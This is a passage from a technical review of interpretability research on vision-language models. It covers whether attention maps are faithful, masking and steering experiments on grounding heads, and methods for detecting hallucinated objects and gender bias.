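LLaVA-RAD's positive result is misleading because the model gives the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so hiding patches has almost no effect. A rank correlation ignores the size of the effects. Effects of 0.001 and 0.002 have the same ranks as effects of 0.1 and 0.2, so the attention map can correctly rank effects that hardly matter. A correlation like this is informative only if the model uses the image.

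Qwen3-VL shows a different mismatch. Radiologists' boxes contained 19.8% of its attention but only 3.1% of the measured effect, so its attention map would look more medically sensible than the evidence its answers seem to depend on.

As a control, the researchers tested Grad-CAM maps from two X-ray classifiers. Both classifiers' maps matched the radiologists' regions significantly better than shuffled maps did, which shows that the localisation test can detect a good map. But the comparison with the VLMs is less clear-cut than the paper suggests. The highest point of one classifier's map hit the annotated region 37.5% of the time, 12.5 percentage points above the shuffled control. The highest point of the gradient-weighted attention map from a fine-tuned version of MedGemma hit it 39.7% of the time, 17.1 percentage points above its control.

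The researchers also report that one classifier passed an insertion test, which restores patches in the map's order and measures how quickly the answer returns. The map's order scored 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. They say both classifiers also pass the test that hides patches, but they give correlations only for the VLMs, so it is unclear how high a correlation a faithful map would have produced.

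That matters because hiding a single patch is a weak intervention. An enlarged heart covers many patches, and losing one may leave plenty of evidence, much as hiding one dog leaves the other. This could make the measured effects very noisy. Integrated gradients, which is based directly on how the output responds to the input, also correlated negatively with the size of the effects, at −0.276 for MedGemma. When such different methods all correlate negatively with the reference map, the reference may be part of the problem. But noise alone would normally push the correlations towards zero, so it doesn't explain why they are negative.

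The tests on CheXagent, a specialised X-ray model, hid larger regions. The model's attention wasn't available, so the researchers hid the radiologist's whole box and compared the effect with that of hiding a random region of the same size. On one dataset, the difference was 0.038, too small to rule out chance. On another, it was 0.568 with a grey fill and 0.692 with blur, so grey patches alone can't explain the result. The model therefore relied on the annotated region in the second dataset, but not clearly in the first.

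### When hiding the attended region costs 47 points

Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, found a much stronger link between attention and answers. Their system, DLR, builds on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. While reasoning, the VLM writes a statement that needs checking against the image. A separate module, the visual grounder, uses that statement to attend to the image and passes 32 vectors back to the VLM, which then continues its answer.

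The researchers masked the regions that received the most attention from this module and tested DLR on V*, the benchmark of small details in large pictures:

| Picture | Accuracy on V* |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 83.8% |
| Random regions masked | 77.7% |
| The same number of attended regions masked | 36.5% |

Masking the attended regions lowered the V* score by 47.3 points, while random masking lowered it by 6.1. V* is multiple-choice, so the score with the attended regions masked is probably close to guessing. The gap between the two drops shows that the module marks regions the system needs.

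Masking the highlighted region doesn't show that the information reaches the answer through the module's attention, because masking changes the picture for the whole system, including the underlying VLM. If the question is about the colour of a small sign, hiding the sign removes the answer however the system normally finds it. A human-drawn box around the sign might pass the same test, although it contains no information about how the model works.

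DLR's training also targets the module's attention, with a small extra reward when the system answers correctly and the attention resembles a map from another image-text model. Removing this reward lowered accuracy on V* only from 83.8% to 82.6%. But Zhu and colleagues report the masking test only for the full system, so it is unclear how much the reward contributes to the 47-point drop.

### What separates the cases

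The studies differ most obviously in which attention they measured. Zhu and colleagues tested a module trained to retrieve visual evidence. Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged a VLM's ordinary attention over all heads in layers 10 to 20, and found similarly poor overlap with the radiologists' boxes when they checked other layers. *AnswerMap* tested a selected layer, the last layer and a method that combines layers. Neither negative study tested the few localisation heads that Kang and colleagues found, so the negative results are evidence against averaged attention but don't show whether selected heads are faithful.

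Averaging attention could easily hide a useful signal. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) found that attention in four VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-8B, concentrates disproportionately along the image border, which in a chest X-ray often contains little of medical interest. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied ten VLMs and found that once sinks are removed, the strongest attention often falls on the object in question. Giving the models a crop of that region improved accuracy in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.3 points on average. This suggests that attention with the sinks removed can be used to find useful evidence, but not that the original answer depended on that evidence.

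*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) found that the shape of attention barely predicted whether an answer was correct, even in the heads selected for contributing most to the output. But those heads weren't selected for locating objects, and a wrong answer can also depend on the region that a map marks. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* provides evidence about location, with examples where attention on the described object remains with only its selected heads and largely disappears without them.

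The tasks also differ in how much of the image holds the evidence. A question in V* often depends on one small object, so hiding that object removes nearly all the evidence. Many GQA questions have clues in several places, and a finding on an X-ray may cover a large area. The size of the intervention also varies. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* hid the 30% of patches with the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8.2 to 11.3 points in three families of VLMs, even though ordinary attention hardly predicted which answers were correct. Hiding that much of a picture at random would probably lower accuracy somewhat too.

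Faithfulness may also vary between pictures within the same model. *AnswerMap* cites a 2026 study by Song and colleagues, which found that the faithfulness of attention depends on the input and that often no single attended region is necessary. The photograph with two dogs would be one such case. An average over many pictures would then mix cases where one region determines the answer with cases where any of several regions could support it.

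*VAttnPO* (2026) holds that attention is neither a causal explanation nor arbitrary. The researchers ranked the words in Qwen3-VL-8B's responses by how much attention in a single layer went to the relevant part of the picture. The ranking distinguished words with different intervention effects, even among words at similar positions in the response.

A fairer comparison would keep the model, pictures and questions the same and change only the map. Researchers could select equally large regions using averaged attention, localisation heads, a human-drawn box and random choice, then test the model with each region deleted and with each region shown by itself. If the localisation heads did as well as the human-drawn box, their maps would mark the evidence the answer needs. To test whether the answer also depends on those heads, researchers would have to change the heads themselves and leave the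 picture intact.

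## Testing whether the attention heads are needed

An attention head can attend to the dog in every photograph without helping the model produce the word "dog". Researchers test whether heads contribute by masking or steering them.

### Masking and steering

Masking stops a set of heads from attending to the image. Researchers subtract a very large number from those heads' attention scores for the image tokens, so softmax gives the tokens no weight. If the answer gets worse, the model needed the information those heads were taking from the image.

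Steering forces the heads to attend to a chosen region. Researchers add a number to the scores for that region and subtract it from the scores for the rest of the image. If the answer changes to match the region, the heads can control what the model writes about.

Suppose a head normally puts 0.70 of its weight on text, 0.10 on the dog and 0.20 on the rest of the image. The "strength" here is the number added or subtracted when steering:

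| | Text | Dog | Rest of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Masked | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered to the dog, strength 3 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Steered to the dog, strength 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At the higher strength, the head also stops reading the text.

Masking and steering a head can give different results. If ten heads deliver the same information about the dog, masking one changes nothing, but steering that one toward the bench could still put "bench" into the answer. Conversely, a head might supply the outline the model needs to draw a box, while other heads determine that the box should go around the dog. Masking that head would spoil the box, but steering it toward the bench wouldn't move the box there.

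### Visual retrieval heads

*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, from August 2026, relies on masking. The researchers asked VLMs to write the coordinates of a box around a described object, and recorded each head's attention while the model wrote its answer:

score of a head = average, over photographs and answer tokens, of its total attention inside the human-drawn box

The researchers call the top-scoring heads visual retrieval heads. Finding these heads requires photographs with human-drawn boxes. They used 200 photographs, but 5 to 10 gave nearly the same heads.

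They then set the output of the top 20 heads to zero and tested the model on RefCOCO. As a control, they did the same to 20 random heads from outside the selected set. The table shows the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5:

| Model | Unchanged | 20 random heads masked | 20 retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 86.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 91.1% | 20.4% |
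| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 92.5% | 8.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 88.9% | 32.1% |

The paper reports a loss of up to 80 points, which is a slight understatement, since InternVL3-8B lost almost 85. It covers eleven VLMs and five benchmarks, but tests only the four models in the table on all five. It tests the other seven only on RefCOCO, where masking the retrieval heads reduced their scores to between 5.0% and 21.4%. Masking random heads lowered these seven models' scores by at most 8 points.

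When Qwen2.5-VL-7B made errors with these heads masked, it still wrote properly formatted boxes but put them in the wrong place, so general damage to the model's writing doesn't explain the losses. The same heads also mattered for tasks that don't involve writing a box. On seven sets of questions about attributes, counting, spatial relations and other visual tasks, masking them lowered the four main models' scores by 9 to 41 points, while masking random heads lowered them by at most 5.

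Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored 79.3% with its top five heads masked, but only 9.7% with its top ten masked. Several heads probably carry much the same information, so the score drops sharply only when too few of them are left. Masking the top head alone lowered the score by about one point, so researchers who tested heads one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered.

Setting a head's output to zero removes more than hiding the image from the head does, because it also removes what the head reads from the text. These results therefore show that the model needs the heads, but not that it needs them only for what they read from the image.

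### Gaze Heads

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, used steering instead. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels, asked what was happening in each panel in turn, and recorded attention from the last token of the prompt:

gaze score of a head = average, over the six questions, of its attention on the panel in question

A head would score 1 if it put all its weight on the correct panel for every question, and 1/6 if it always put all its weight on the third panel.

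They steered the 100 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,152, towards one panel and asked the model a general question about the strip. Another model, Claude Sonnet, judged which panel the answer described. Across 3,000 attempts, the answer matched the chosen panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. Steering random heads gave 14.6%, and steering every head gave 0.9% because the model no longer produced usable text. On ordinary photographs from COCO, the answer named the object in the chosen region 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for random heads.

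Not every model has heads like these. The best result was 39.0% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 8.3% for Bunny-3B. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads may develop only when training adjusts the image encoder together with the language model, but they haven't tested this directly.

### Twelve ways of finding heads

The two studies chose their heads differently and tested them differently, so their results can't be compared directly. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, published in October, applied both tests to heads found in twelve ways, using Qwen3-VL-8B. All twelve ways rank heads by their attention to one picture in a strip of six, and they differ in three choices:

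- The question either gives a position ("What is happening in the third panel from the left?") or describes an object ("Find the truck").
- The attention comes from the last token of the prompt, from the words of the question, or from the words of the answer.
- The pictures are either comic panels or COCO photographs.

They took the top 100 heads each time and counted how many stayed the same when they changed one choice:

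| What changed | Heads in common, out of 100 (median) |
|---|---|
| Only the sample of pictures | 96 to 99 (range) |
| Comics or photographs | 84 |
| Type of question | 55 |
| Tokens whose attention they read | 49 |

An overlap of 49 heads is well above the roughly 9 that two random sets of 100 would share. But about half the heads in a published list may be there because of which token the researchers happened to read.

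To find out whether the model needs each set, Kadir and Sonntag hid the image from its heads and asked a four-way multiple-choice question about a photograph. They compared two drops in the probability of the correct answer, one with the right photograph and one with an unrelated photograph:

necessity score = drop with the right photograph − drop with the unrelated photograph

For one set, masking lowered the probability from 0.995 to 0.883 with the right photograph, a drop of 0.112. With the unrelated photograph, it rose from 0.217 to 0.230, a drop of −0.013. The score is 0.112 + 0.013 = 0.125. In the main run, the twelve sets scored as follows, with comics first and photographs second:

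| Tokens whose attention they read | Question gives a position | Question describes an object |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | −0.009, −0.002 | 0.002, −0.002 |
| Words of the question | 0.043, 0.036 | 0.116, 0.126 |
| Words of the answer | 0.017, 0.038 | 0.030, 0.010 |

Heads found from the question's words made a measurable difference, especially when the question described an object, but heads found from the last token did not.

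Kadir and Sonntag also checked whether any large disruption would produce a similar score. They disrupted attention sinks, three whole layers, random sets of 200 and 400 heads, and heads that mostly attend to text, and none of these scored above 0.025. Disrupting the 100 heads that attend most to the image gave a score of −0.002, so high attention to the image doesn't make a head necessary.

Even the largest effect is modest, because the model still gave the right answer a probability of 0.883 when those heads had no access to the image. A second, harder test put four photographs in a grid and compared hiding the relevant one from the heads with hiding another. Hiding the relevant photograph from the best set of heads had 53% of the effect of greying it out, and no last-token set accounted for more than 1%. The answer-word heads also clearly mattered in this test, accounting for between 25%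 and 37%.

The last-token result doesn't hold for every model. In Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the two last-token sets had a small effect. In Qwen3.5-9B, the one last-token set tested scored 0.223, about the same as the sets found from the question's words.

*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* also tested which tokens to use for finding the heads, and got a different ranking. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking 20 heads found from the answer's tokens lowered box accuracy to 20.4%, compared with 51.1% for 20 heads found from the prompt. With 50 heads the order reversed, with accuracy at 9.3% for the answer's tokens and 7.2% for the prompt. The difference in tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A model has to keep looking up the object's position while it writes coordinates, but in a multiple-choice question it can recognise the object before it starts to answer.

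### What a rank test can show

Kadir and Sonntag compared each set with random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer. They counted how many of the R random sets scored at least as high as the discovered set, and called that number b:

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

If the discovered set were no better than a random one, it would be equally likely to take any of the R + 1 places in a ranking with R random sets. It would therefore beat all 20 random sets by chance with probability 1/21, or 0.048, and all 250 with probability 1/251, or 0.004.

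Testing twelve sets makes it more likely that at least one will do well by luck, so a p-value of 0.048 isn't enough for any one of them. The researchers used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12. With 20 random sets for comparison, the lowest possible corrected value is 0.57. Reaching the usual limit of 0.05 takes at least 239 random sets, and 250 can bring the value down to 0.048. The researchers ran 250 only for the two sets with the highest necessity scores, and both beat all 250. Seven of the twelve sets had beaten all 20 random sets in the smaller comparison, when we would expect fewer than one to do so by luck, so the necessity effect probably isn't limited to the two top-scoring sets.

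With a single random set of heads, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. This matters less when random sets vary little, as in Kadir and Sonntag's masking tests. Their 250 random sets had an average score near zero and a standard deviation of 0.007, so almost any one of them would have been a fair comparison for a score of 0.126. The single random control in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* is therefore less of a weakness than it looks, particularly as removing the retrieval heads did far more damage than removing random heads in all eleven models. But that study removed the heads' whole output, while Kadir and Sonntag hid only the image, so the variation between random sets may differ.

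### Why the steering results are uncertain

For steering, a single random set is nearly useless. Kadir and Sonntag steered heads towards one of four photographs in a grid and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct answer:

steering score = probability when steered to the correct photograph − probability when steered to a wrong one

None of the twelve discovered sets scored significantly higher than its random sets (the lowest p-value was 0.14). The set with the highest necessity score had a steering score of 0.148, while its random sets averaged 0.147. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so someone who compared the discovered heads with only one random set could conclude that they steer very well or hardly at all, depending on which set was drawn.

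This is a problem for *Gaze Heads*, whose main experiment used one random set of 100 heads from layers 20 to 35. The gaze heads are mostly in layers 20 to 28, so many of the random heads were in later layers, where a change has fewer remaining layers through which to affect the answer. Heads found with the *Gaze Heads* score also failed the necessity test, with results of −0.009 for comics and −0.002 for photographs.

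The 83.1% result still holds, because pointing those heads at a panel did make the model describe it. It is still uncertain whether other heads from the same layers would have had the same effect, though some evidence suggests they wouldn't. Gandikota and Bau repeated the experiment on ten models with a random control in each, and the random heads always did worse than the gaze heads, scoring between 0% and 31%. Kadir and Sonntag used a different task and didn't repeat the comic-strip experiment with many random sets of heads.

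The strength of the steering may also hide a difference between discovered and random heads. Both studies used an extreme setting that puts all of a head's weight on the chosen region, as in the last row of the first table. In Kadir and Sonntag's study, the discovered heads normally put 17% to 24% of their weight on the image, and random heads only about 5%. Extreme steering raises both to 100%, which could erase the difference that distinguished the discovered heads.

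A small trial by Kadir and Sonntag fits this explanation. At a steering strength of 3, the two sets with the highest necessity scores had steering scores of 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. But the trial used only five random sets for each, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/6. The finding that discovered heads steer no better than random ones therefore applies only to very strong steering.

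### Two routes from the image to the answer

In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason why last-token heads can seem unnecessary. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of panels, with a shape and a letter in each panel, and asked "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ended with "Answer:", so the model produced its answer at the colon.

The main technique, activation patching, is to run the model on two pictures with different questions and copy part of the calculation from one run into the other. Suppose the first question is about a star in panel 5 and the second is about a heart in panel 2. If copying some heads' output from the first run into the second makes the model answer with the letter in panel 5 of the second picture, those heads must have carried the location.

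At the word "star", 16 heads match the word to a panel, and copying their output moved the answer in this way 85.9% of the time. Other heads carry the panel's location to the colon, where 32 heads use it to read the letter. Copying those 32 heads' queries, which determine where they attend, moved the answer 74.0% of the time. Copying from the same number of random heads in the same layers never did. Copying queries is a gentler form of steering than forcing all of a head's attention onto one region, because the model itself produced the queries.

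The researchers call these 32 heads gaze heads too, and 23 of them are among the 100 that Gandikota and Bau published. Copying the queries of all 100 published heads moved the answer only 64.2% of the time, so choosing heads by their effect gave a smaller and more effective set than choosing them by their attention.

But when the researchers blocked the 32 heads from attending to the image, the model still answered correctly 88.2% of the time, because the tokens between "star" and the colon had also picked up the letter and could pass it on. When the researchers blocked both routes, only 2.6% of the answers were still correct. When they let only the word "star" and the 32 heads at the colon attend to the image, 95.1% were still correct. The heads at the colon are therefore enough to extract the letter once the panel has been located at the word "star", but the model doesn't need them as long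 as the tokens in between can supply the letter.

The same thing probably happened in Kadir and Sonntag's masking tests, which used the same model. Masking their strongest set only at the words of the question and its options gave a necessity score of 0.140, at least as high as masking it everywhere, while masking it only at the last token gave a score of zero. Neo and colleagues had already found hints of such an indirect route in LLaVA in their blocking experiment.

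### Naming an object and locating it

The experiments so far treat grounding as one ability, but a model may use different heads to name a dog and to draw a box around it. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, tested both tasks on the same COCO photographs. They first changed the image tokens to see what information each task needs. The box scores below are averages over IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9:

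| Change to the image tokens | LLaVA-7B: box | LLaVA-7B: name | InternVL3.5-8B: box | InternVL3.5-8B: name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 58.1% | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Object's tokens removed | 5.9% | 19.4% | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| At least as many random tokens removed | 35.1% | 56.6% | 70.5% | 83.0% |
| Object's tokens shuffled among themselves | 35.3% | 58.4% | 37.7% | 83.2% |
| All tokens shuffled | 1.9% | 62.4% | 4.7% | 81.2% |

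Naming an object and locating it both depend heavily on the object's own tokens. Shuffling the whole picture has little effect on naming but nearly always makes the predicted box wrong. A model can name a dog as long as dog-like tokens appear somewhere, but it also needs their positions to locate the dog.

The researchers then copied random tokens from inside an object into the area around it. The predicted boxes grew to match the enlarged area, even though the copied parts made no sense together, such as an eye below a mouth. The researchers conclude that the model draws its box around object-like tokens almost regardless of how they are arranged.

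That conclusion fits LLaVA-7B, which lost nothing when the researchers shuffled the object's tokens, but it doesn't fit InternVL3.5-8B, which lost 35 points. Before shuffling, InternVL's boxes are much more precise than LLaVA's. Its tokens may contain details about the object's edges that become misleading when the tokens move, but the experiment doesn't test this.

To find the heads for each task, Schaumlöffel and colleagues used 50 photographs and a second version of each with the object painted out. They ran the model on the version without the object while copying in one head's output from the original. They measured the effect with perplexity, P, which is higher when the model considers the correct answer less likely:

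share restored = (P without object − P after copying) / (P without object − P with object)

If perplexity is 10 without the object, 2 with it, and 6 after copying one head's output, that head restores (10 − 6) / (10 − 2), or half of the effect.

Only a few heads restored much, and they were mostly different for naming and locating. The top 10 heads for each task had two in common in LLaVA and one in InternVL. The top 50 had 15 to 20 in common, depending on the model. That is far more than expected by chance, since two random sets of 50 from LLaVA-7B's 1,024 heads would share two or three.

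Naming an object and locating it are also connected, since removing the heads that matter most for naming made the model's boxes much worse. Schaumlöffel and colleagues therefore suggested that the model first identifies the object and then locates it. Their control was weak, however, because it removed heads they had already found to have almost no effect. Removing random heads from the same layers would have been a fairer comparison.

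### A checklist for claims about grounding heads

Anyone who claims that certain heads tie words to image regions should be able to meet these requirements:

- **Report how the heads were chosen.** This includes the tokens whose attention the researchers read, the type of question and the pictures. Test pictures should be separate from those used to choose the heads.
- **Change the word and keep the picture.** As in the swapped-phrases control for maps, the heads' attention should move from the dog to the bench when the word changes from "dog" to "bench".
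- **Mask the heads, and specify what the masking removes.** Hiding the image from a head tests less than setting its whole output to zero. A good test also hides the relevant object and, separately, another region of the same size.
- **Use enough random sets from the same layers.** Testing n sets of heads with the rank test takes at least 20n − 1 random sets to reach 0.05 after correction, which is 19 for one claim and 239 for twelve.
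- **Rule out general damage.** The model should still write fluent, properly formatted answers. Masking attention sinks, or the heads that attend most to the image, should have much less effect.
- **Try different numbers of heads.** Five may seem unimportant when ten are essential.
- **Look for other routes before calling heads unnecessary.** If masking does nothing, the same information may reach the answer through other tokens or heads.
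- **Steer at several strengths, towards both right and wrong regions.** Copying a query from another run is a useful alternative to forcing all of a head's weight onto one place.
- **Check that the questions require the picture.** In one of Kadir and Sonntag's tasks, built from maths questions, the model scored 85.0% with a blank grey image and 82.5% with the real one. Masking heads on such a task says very little about grounding.

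## Using the maps to catch wrong answers and invented objects

A word-region map is more useful for catching some kinds of mistakes in a VLM's answers than others.

### Focused attention and right answers

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* tested 3,090 questions and found that whether a model's attention was focused on one spot or scattered did not help predict whether its answer was correct. The study averaged attention over all heads, kept only the brightest part of each map and counted the separate blobs. The correlation between the number of blobs and a correct answer was 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.034 to 0.036. A second measure, of how widely attention was spread, did not predict correctness any better.

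Yet hiding the patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points, as noted earlier. These results can both be true because masking compares the same questions with and without the patches, while the correlation compares different questions. Suppose a model correctly answers 70 of 100 questions where its attention is focused and 70 of 100 where it is scattered, so focus doesn't correlate with accuracy. If hiding the most-attended patches lowers both scores to 60, the patches still mattered in both groups.

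LLaVA sometimes failed even when its attention was tightly on the right object, as with the chair it said wasn't there. About 22% of its correct answers came with scattered attention, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as "Is this a rainy day?", where scattered attention is reasonable.

Neither measure accounts for where the focus is, so the result rules out sharpness as a warning sign, but it doesn't show whether someone could catch errors by checking that the focus is on the right object. Even that check would miss some errors. When the researchers showed PaliGemma a dog with a collar and asked "Is the dog wearing a collar?", its attention was sharply focused on the dog, but it answered "No".

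Other signals predicted errors much better on POPE's questions about objects. Here the AUC is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one:

| Predictor | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| How focused the attention is | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| The model's probability for its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
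| Classifier trained on the model's internal vectors | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Sampling ten answers needs no training but takes ten times as much compute. The classifier takes little compute to run, but it needs training on answers already marked right or wrong, and it isn't always the best choice. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, the classifier scored 0.795, below the 0.892 scored by the model's own probability.

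A classifier trained on LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers reached 0.725 on POPE. The maps therefore contain some information about errors, but a person could not easily see it.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, from June 2026, reports the same study as the May paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. The two share a first author (Logan Mann), a code repository, the 3,090 questions, and the main correlations and masking losses. Some of their other results differ. For example, on LLaVA-Bench, a set of 90 open-ended questions, the classifier for PaliGemma scores 0.834 in the May paper and 0.738 in the June one. The June paper gives identical POPE and LLaVA-Bench scores for all three models, which may be a copying error.

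### Detecting and removing invented objects

VLMs sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture, which researchers call object hallucination. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, looked for these objects by decoding the image tokens with the logit lens. For each object in a caption, they calculated:

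internal confidence = highest probability of the object's name, over all image tokens and layers

If some token decodes to "dog" with a probability of 0.6, the dog is probably real. If the highest probability across all tokens is 0.04, the model probably invented the dog. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.1 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.2 for InstructBLIP, another VLM. *AnswerMap* also uses a map's highest value to flag invented objects.

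The same probabilities, taken patch by patch, show where the object is. On ImageNet photographs, the resulting maps had an average IoU of 54.3% with the human-drawn masks, compared with 39.3% for LLaVA's raw attention.

Jiang and colleagues then removed the suspect objects by editing the image tokens, a method they call ProjectAway. They pass the word "dog" through the language model and save its vector t. For every image token k whose dot product with t is positive, they compute:

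new k = k − α · (k · t / ‖t‖²) · t

Suppose k is (3, 1) and t is (2, 0). The dot product is 6 and ‖t‖² is 4, so with α = 1 the new token is (3, 1) − 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 1), which has no component in the direction of "dog". But for LLaVA the researchers set α to 3.5, which would give (−7.5, 1). At that setting, the edit makes the tokens point strongly away from "dog" instead of only removing it.

Removing objects one at a time worked much better on invented objects than on real ones:

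| Model | Invented objects that disappeared from the caption | Real objects that disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 83.3% | 16.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.0% | 6.9% |

This makes false alarms less harmful, since a real dog that the detector flags by mistake will usually stay in the caption. Together, detection and removal reduced the number of invented objects in 500 captions from 564 to 419 for InstructBLIP and from 583 to 444 for LLaVA. OPERA, an earlier method that penalises certain attention patterns while the model writes, left 472 for InstructBLIP and 462 for LLaVA.

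The edited captions also seem to contain new invented objects. When the researchers used human annotations to identify LLaVA's invented objects and tried to remove them all at once, 72.8% disappeared. But the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell only from 14.6% to 11.2%. If nothing had replaced the missing objects, it would have fallen to about 4%.

The edit may also affect the picture's other content. *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination* (2026) warns that a direction derived from text alone may overlap with parts of the vectors that the model needs to process the image. ProjectAway uses such a direction, but the captions in these tests kept nearly all their real objects.

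### Detectors that ignore the picture

A detector can score well without using the image at all. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, compared seven detectors with a very simple rule, which is that the later an object comes in a caption, the more likely it is to be invented. These are some of the average AUCs over six VLMs:

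| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Position in the caption | 0.797 |
| Total attention from the word to the image | 0.813 |
| Total attention from the word to earlier words | 0.812 |
| Internal confidence | 0.762 |
| Probability of the word when the model wrote it | 0.703 |

The two attention totals barely beat the rule, and tests suggest that they mostly measure the same thing it does, an object's position in the caption. When Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, moving it earlier, the totals changed. To check whether the missing content was responsible, they instead replaced those sentences with uninformative ones. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 93% of the change in one total and 98% in the other. Internal confidence can't depend on this position, because the image tokens come before the caption.

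They also kept the captions and replaced every photograph with a blank grey image, which should make any detector that uses the picture fail. Detection based on internal confidence fell to chance or below, but the attention detectors worked almost as well as before. When the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, invented objects appeared earlier in the captions, and the attention detectors dropped to near chance. Internal confidence is therefore the better basis for an inspector's warning, despite its lower average score.

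However, its advantage over the word's probability is smaller than the original results suggested. Jiang and colleagues reported an AUC 45% higher for LLaVA and 50% higher for InstructBLIP. For the same LLaVA model, Chen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.786, about 9% higher than the 0.724 for the word's probability. One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues used the highest probability among a word's pieces, while Chen and colleagues used only the first piece's. The later pieces of a long word are easy to guess from the first, so they get high probabilities even when the object is invented.

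Internal confidence can also miss inventions that depend on the picture. Chen and colleagues separated these from inventions that the model would still write with a blank image. Detectors that read the model's internals beat simple word probabilities only on the blank-image group. If the image encoder mistakes a dark bush for a dog, the bush's tokens may decode to "dog" with high confidence, so both the detector and the map will support the wrong answer.

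Combining signals improves detection. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.51 for a classifier that used position alone to 0.71 for one that used position and all seven detectors. Some useful signals don't involve a map. Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026) found in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* that a model's predictions settle in earlier layers for true words than for invented ones.

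### Right answers for the wrong reason

A caption can be correct even though the model guessed part of it from the surroundings. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied captioning models that used objects such as laptops and snowboards to choose between "man" and "woman". Its photographs showed about three men for every woman. A standard model used the wrong word for 12.8% of the people in a test set with that ratio, and for 19.3% in a set with equal numbers of men and women. The increase suggests a bias towards "man", but doesn't show which part of the picture the model used.

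The researchers made maps for the gendered word, both with Grad-CAM and by hiding one part of the image at a time. They then checked whether the highest point fell on the person. In one example, the standard model wrote the correct word but its map marked something other than the person, which someone checking only the caption would have missed.

They also trained a model, Equalizer, to rely on the person. When the person is hidden, the training penalises any difference between the probabilities of "man" and "woman". If "woman" has a probability of 0.5 and "man" 0.2, the penalty is 0.3. When the person is visible, a second penalty is smaller if the model clearly favours one of the two words, but the model can still write "person". Equalizer made fewer errors, and its maps marked the person more often. Those maps are not fully independent evidence, because one of the two kinds is made by hiding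 parts of the image, and the training also hides people. The training also needs location labels, in the form of human-drawn outlines of people.

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tests four VLMs on images of people whose gender isn't visible. The researchers generated images of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, such as firefighter, nurse and chef, with 60 images for most occupations. A human annotator discarded any image with visible signs of gender. The researchers asked each model what the person was doing and, separately, whether the person was male or female, then compared the answers with the model's internal representations.

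When an image shows no evidence of a person's gender, a gendered answer must come from the setting or from a general preference for one word. Testing a model on such images is more direct than checking a map, because there is no correct region for the model to use. Making the model choose between "male" and "female" will reveal a preference that it might never express in an ordinary description, so an open question better indicates what users would see.

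### The right place with the wrong description

*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can describe the differences between two nearly identical photographs. It contains 3,000 pairs, made by recolouring, removing or moving objects in COCO images. Two-thirds of the pairs have one difference, and the rest have two to five.

The researchers compared attention maps with TAM's word maps and identified two kinds of failure. In "perceptual blindness", almost none of the model's attention is on the changed region, and it guesses. In "perception-reasoning dissociation", its attention is on the right region but the description is wrong. For instance, it might describe a chair as having moved when the chair changed colour. Their examples illustrate both failures but don't show how common each one is.

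An attention map could help an inspector recognise blindness, but in a dissociation the map would look right, because it marks the chair without showing whether the chair moved or changed colour. PaliGemma's answer about the dog's collar is the same kind of error. For claims about colour, number or position, the map mainly helps by showing the inspector which part of the photograph to check.

The benchmark's scores are weaker evidence for dissociation than Lv and colleagues suggest. The best of the 12 models, GLM-4.5V, scored 92.5% for sensitivity to differences, but only 58.3% of the differences it described were real. They call this pattern "seeing but lying". However, the sensitivity score measures only how close the model's count is to the true count:

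sensitivity = 1 − |reported number − true number| / true number (or zero, if this is negative)

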